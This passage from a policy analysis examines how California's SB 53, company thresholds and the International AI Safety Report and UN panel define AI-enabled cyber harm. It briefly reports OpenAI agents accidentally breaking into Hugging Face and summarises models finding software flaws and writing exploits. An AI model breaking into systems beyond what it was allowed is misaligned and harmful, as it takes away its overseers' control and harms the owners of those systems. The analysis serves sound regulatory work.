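This explains the wording but doesn't justify leaving out the gang. The committee also argued that a frontier model can now supply the skill a large attack needs, which applies equally whether or not a gang supervises its model. The committee's paragraph on the danger of cyberattacks is about malicious groups that use AI. The law's findings include the phrase "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", which most readers would take to include people hacking with AI.

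The drafters also wrote a rule about assistance with weapons. A model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical or biological weapon falls within the definition however closely a person supervises it. So the law covers a terrorist who directs the model at every step of making a nerve agent, but probably not a gang that directs it at a few points in an attack on a hospital. This is the clearest sign that the drafters chose the narrow cyber wording and could have written it more broadly.

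The committee may have worded the definition partly to spare defenders, although it didn't mention this in its explanation. The definition doesn't cover security staff who supervise an AI tool, but the severity threshold already protects them, since an authorised test of a hospital's network should not injure 50 people. The wording also doesn't exempt the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which found and patched flaws without human help. The definition depends on whether a person supervises the hacking, but what matters to defenders is whether the hacking is authorised.

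The drafters may have wanted to cover only catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues give this some support, since they write that full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and could allow attacks at much greater scale. But a gang that automates 80–90% of the effort may already have removed most of that bottleneck, and a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion excludes ordinary crime even without the supervision test.

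Politics is another likely explanation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether a model could "cause or materially enable" critical harms, which seems broad enough to cover the gang. Its successor had to be narrower to become law. But the committee's list of concessions to opponents doesn't include the supervision wording, so this is a guess. New York legislators had a similar idea before they copied California's text. TechRepublic describes their earlier bill as covering a model that commits crimes "without meaningful human intervention".

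SB 53's drafters were partly right to look beyond the evidence they had. When Newsom signed the law in September 2025, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A law based strictly on the evidence of 2025 would have covered the gang but might well have missed this accidental break-in.

That is a good reason to keep the clause on unsupervised attacks, but not to rely on it alone. California could add "expert-level assistance" with a cyberattack to the definition, copy the existing thresholds, and exempt work that the owner of the target system has authorised. It would be harder to decide what counts as expert-level help with hacking, because neither the report nor RAND's trial provides a measure that would work for current models.

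## Can one scientific report serve as the common basis for rules on AI cyber harm?

A single scientific report could give lawmakers in different countries a shared vocabulary for AI cyberattacks and a shared account of what is still unknown. But to write laws on AI hacking, they also need current evidence about what models can do and a decision about how much harm is too much, and a yearly research summary is a poor source for either.

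### Why share one report?

The simplest argument for using one report is that it would give regulators shared terms. California, the EU and Britain each test for AI cyber harm differently, so a company that sells one model in all three places has to assess the same hospital break-in in three ways, and regulators who compare their incident figures will be comparing different events. If all three used the report's terms for AI that helps with single tasks, AI that people steer only at critical points, and AI that attacks alone, they could compare results even if their rules differed. The terms are simple enough to spread. TechInformed's trade article *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* explains the 2026 edition by distinguishing AI that assists from AI that executes.

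The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, made a broader version of the argument. It used the example of climate change to suggest that countries need a shared, science-based understanding of a problem before they can act on it together.

Most countries also can't test the most capable models themselves. AISI needed five months and outside specialists to build Zero Energy. A UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Without their own laboratories, legislators in those countries can choose between the report, a foreign government's tests and the AI companies' own claims.

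But evidence from other countries may not fit local conditions. The UN panel also found that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, and that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money and a local language. The International AI Safety Report's cyber chapter leaves out attacks that work purely by tricking people, so a Kenyan legislator may find little in it about a kind of attack that matters a good deal in Kenya.

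The last argument for using the International AI Safety Report is its relative independence. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and a government institute answers to its own ministers. The report relies on industry sources and has a mostly British secretariat, but it is still more independent of any one company than that company's own publications are, and more independent of any one government than AISI is.

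The UN panel shows how hard it is to keep a distance from the companies being assessed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Members must disclose their interests, which lets readers judge a conflict but doesn't remove it.

### Objections, and how good the replies are

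By the time scientists have written and reviewed a synthesis, AI has advanced. The 2026 edition's claim about long attacks was out of date within two months. Writing faster helps only a little. The UN panel wrote its report in about a month and a half, with figures up to May. When it came out on 1 July, the panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that May "already feels like a while ago", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*.

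A legal definition shouldn't contain the newest findings. Lawmakers can take lasting points from a report, such as why a high test score may not predict success in a real attack, and leave the latest scores to regulators. California's Department of Technology has to review the evidence every year, which suits a yearly report. A legislature could write "the latest edition" into a law, but then a group of scientists could change what the law covers without a legislative vote, and the law would depend on a publication that may one day stop.

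Secrecy is a harder problem, because intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about hackers, and AI companies hold the logs of what customers do with their models. The UN panel found that even government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Parliaments can make some of this public by requiring companies to report incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents. If California published the incident reports developers must send it, a later edition of the International AI Safety Report could use them. But classified evidence will stay out of any public synthesis, and a minister who gets briefings from the NCSC will reasonably trust those more than the synthesis.

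Another issue is the lack of thresholds and recommendations. At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the UN panel hadn't recommended an international body to check new models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

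This is a good reason not to recommend a threshold, but it doesn't explain leaving out the information lawmakers need to choose one. Scientists could write, for example, that a rule for models that can finish The Last Ones would have covered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or that a rule for models that can solve Zero Energy would cover GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawmakers would still have to decide which models to regulate.

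Finally, a government that has left the panel, as the United States has, may dismiss the report as reflecting other countries' politics. A legislature can still cite it. But if two countries are negotiating a joint rule on AI agents that hack across borders, and one of them has disowned the report, they can't use it to settle what the facts are.

### Other sources, often with the same evidence

Lawmakers have at least four other kinds of source for AI hacking, and all four are connected to the report.

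| Source | What it adds | Connection to the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| National cyber agencies, such as the NCSC | Real incidents and classified intelligence | The first Key Update opens its cyber passage with an NCSC forecast |
| AI safety and security institutes, such as AISI | Tests of the newest models | AISI provides most of the secretariat |
| Developers' system cards (the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks) and misuse reports | Results and logs that nobody outside the company has | Company accounts supply most of the evidence of real attacks |
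| The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | A comparison of companies' thresholds | The second Key Update reviews the same kind of company frameworks |

A bill that cites a developer, a security institute and the International AI Safety Report for the same claim may be relying on a single source. For example, the UN panel's own report warns about automatically generated malware in a passage on open-source AI, citing the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's account of an intrusion it disclosed in November 2025. The 2026 edition also relied on Anthropic's account, so the two references amount to one source on that intrusion. The intrusion is also an odd example for a passage on open-source AI, since the attacker used Anthropic's closed models. The panel's bibliography lists the 2026 edition twice, once from the report's website and once as a preprint, so a count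 of its sources would include that edition twice.

A drafter can avoid this by asking who first observed each fact. Anthropic first observed the intrusion, however many reports repeat its account, and the facts about Zero Energy come from AISI, which doesn't sell the models it tested.

### The thresholds that companies share

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has compared its members' cyber thresholds, which is the part of the problem that the International AI Safety Report leaves alone. It found that the companies mostly use variations on two:

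- **Non-expert uplift.** The model significantly helps people with little cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks.
- **Autonomous attack.** The model can carry out a whole attack without human intervention.

These thresholds leave a gap between them. Suppose again that a gang of experienced hackers attacks a hospital with a model that does 80–90% of the work. The attack isn't autonomous, because people approve the important steps, and the hackers aren't novices, so the model might cross neither threshold. The Forum similarly points out that the companies' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

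Some companies' own wording is broader. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, which would probably include the gang's. Anthropic's wording covers a model that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Amazon's wording refers to a moderately skilled attacker, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

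The thresholds are also vague where a law would have to be precise. Companies write that uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement about what these words mean. One of Meta's thresholds is an automated break-in to a corporate network with "best-practice" protection. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy meets this threshold, because Zero Energy had no security team and one password protection was off, and the Forum found little agreement on what best practice is.

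The Forum's most useful contribution for lawmakers may be its account of the four ways to set a threshold:

- Computing power is easy to measure but says little about danger.
- The probability and severity of harm would be the most direct measure, but nobody can estimate them reliably.
- Capability, such as passing a particular test, is a better guide than computing power and easier to measure than risk.
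- An outcome, such as a specified kind of attack, links a model to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

The Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need a closer look, then comparing those models with a reference model. EU and California laws already do something like the first step, using computing power to decide which developers and models to cover. California's law then uses an outcome to define catastrophe, but its weakness is that it has no agreed test of capability in between.

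The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count small increases in skill across thousands of novice attackers, or only help that lets one attacker carry out an enormous attack. A clause limited to a "single incident", like California's, covers only the second case.

### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The idea came from an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the panel's terms, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality. Their job is to write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter "thematic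 briefs" when they think these are necessary, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They present the yearly assessment to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum where every country has a seat.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Last word on the text | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military |
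| Hacking in the 2026 text | A chapter of about seven pages | A box of about a page and a half, and shorter passages |
| Americans | Scientists among the writers, but no government nominee | Two members in a personal capacity |

The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and went to all 193 member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the findings hard to dismiss as alarmism, but it probably also makes the report out of date on hacking, where new results arrive before 40 people can agree on the old ones.

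The panel's limit to non-military matters could also make it difficult to decide which cyberattacks it can cover. The panel treats the military side of chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate. If it did the same for hacking, it would have to exclude attacks by a country's armed forces, and it can be hard to tell whether a state's hackers are soldiers, spies or contractors. The International AI Safety Report covers state-sponsored attackers without having to make that distinction.

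### What the UN panel wrote about hacking

The box on cyber capabilities mainly covers finding software flaws and Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Working from publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, a model wrote reliable exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

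The best score on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

The panel understates the rise in security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers went from roughly 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%, but the panel calls it a surge of 1,000%. The rise also can't all be credited to better tools, because a team that makes a special effort to clear old flaws will fix more of them that month whatever tool it uses.

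The box cites pages by Anthropic, which makes the model, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla is the better source because it doesn't sell the model, though it did get early access to it.

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The panel gives no comparable results for getting into an unfamiliar network and reaching the patient records unnoticed. By May, the last month its figures cover, Claude Mythos Preview had finished a test called The Last Ones, a result that would have been more relevant to a law on break-ins.

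On real attacks, the UN panel's summary states only that criminals have used AI to assist in cyberattacks. Its illustrative list of evidence gaps includes biological misuse but not hacking, so a legislator could easily conclude that the evidence on hacking is more settled than it is. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International AI Safety Report that AI's effect on the scale and severity of attacks was uncertain. That report remains the better of the two for drafting a cyber rule, although the UN panel's examples are newer.

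### One co-chair, two reports

Bengio published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report a month before the UN panel elected him and Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026. Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser on that edition, also sits on the UN panel. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, announced that several people from its community had contributed to the UN report.

The UN describes its panel as "complementary" to existing bodies, and its FAQ mentions no merger. The panel's report, however, calls other expert assessments valuable but limited by geography, subject or lack of continuity. The UN's press release presents the preliminary report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, although Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, had by then appeared in two full editions with advisers from about thirty countries.

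The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel seem most likely to divide the work. The UN panel already cites the report's 2026 edition for several of its main arguments, including the "evidence dilemma" over whether to act early or wait. The report could keep supplying technical detail on risks, and the panel could turn it into something that every government receives at once. Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments at a session in February, before he had the second job, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

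But the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report will still compete for the same experts' time. The panel's next yearly report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If the International AI Safety Report kept to its usual timetable, its third edition would appear a few months earlier. A thematic brief on cyberattacks would help more than a second broad survey, but the panel didn't include hacking among its example topics for briefs.

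### How courts and legislatures have used climate reports

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel to the IPCC too. IPCC reports have had far more legal influence than either AI report.

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 is a first-grade use because it cites the IPCC in its operative text. The Act defines "carbon dioxide equivalent", the unit for comparing greenhouse gases, using the best available science, including the IPCC's. In practice, the IPCC supplies a number for each gas. Methane's is about 28, meaning that a tonne of methane warms the planet about as much over a century as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

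The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch state for cutting emissions too slowly. In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to reduce them by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, in which one group of scenarios for limiting warming had rich countries cutting emissions by 25–40% by 2020. The IPCC had worked out what a given limit on warming would require but hadn't recommended the cut. The court decided that the state had a legal duty to do its share.

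The IPCC differs from the AI reports in several ways, including that governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, so a state that contests a summary in court is contesting words it accepted. No government has approved the text of either AI report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a political council that could amend the UN panel's report by a two-thirds majority, but the UN decided not to review or approve the panel's findings. Because Bengio's scientists don't need governments to approve their text, they can publish findings that governments dislike, but governments can also ignore those findings more easily.

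The Dutch case suggests, however, that a finding can influence a court without line-by-line approval from governments. The 25–40% range was in a chapter of the 2007 assessment, and governments accept chapters as a whole without approving each line. The court gave the range weight partly because countries, including the Netherlands, had repeated it at successive UN climate conferences. If governments at the Global Dialogue endorsed a finding about AI hacking in a joint text, a court could treat it similarly, even though the Dialogue can't make binding rules.

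A common basis for rules would still need a finding worth endorsing. Methane has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and regulation doesn't change that effect, so a statute can use one number for years. The harm from AI cyberattacks is harder to express as one lasting number because hackers adapt, defences vary from one hospital to the next, and a new model can double the help AI gives attackers in a few months. The IPCC can also spend most of a decade on a full assessment without its main results going out of date, but a report on AI can't.
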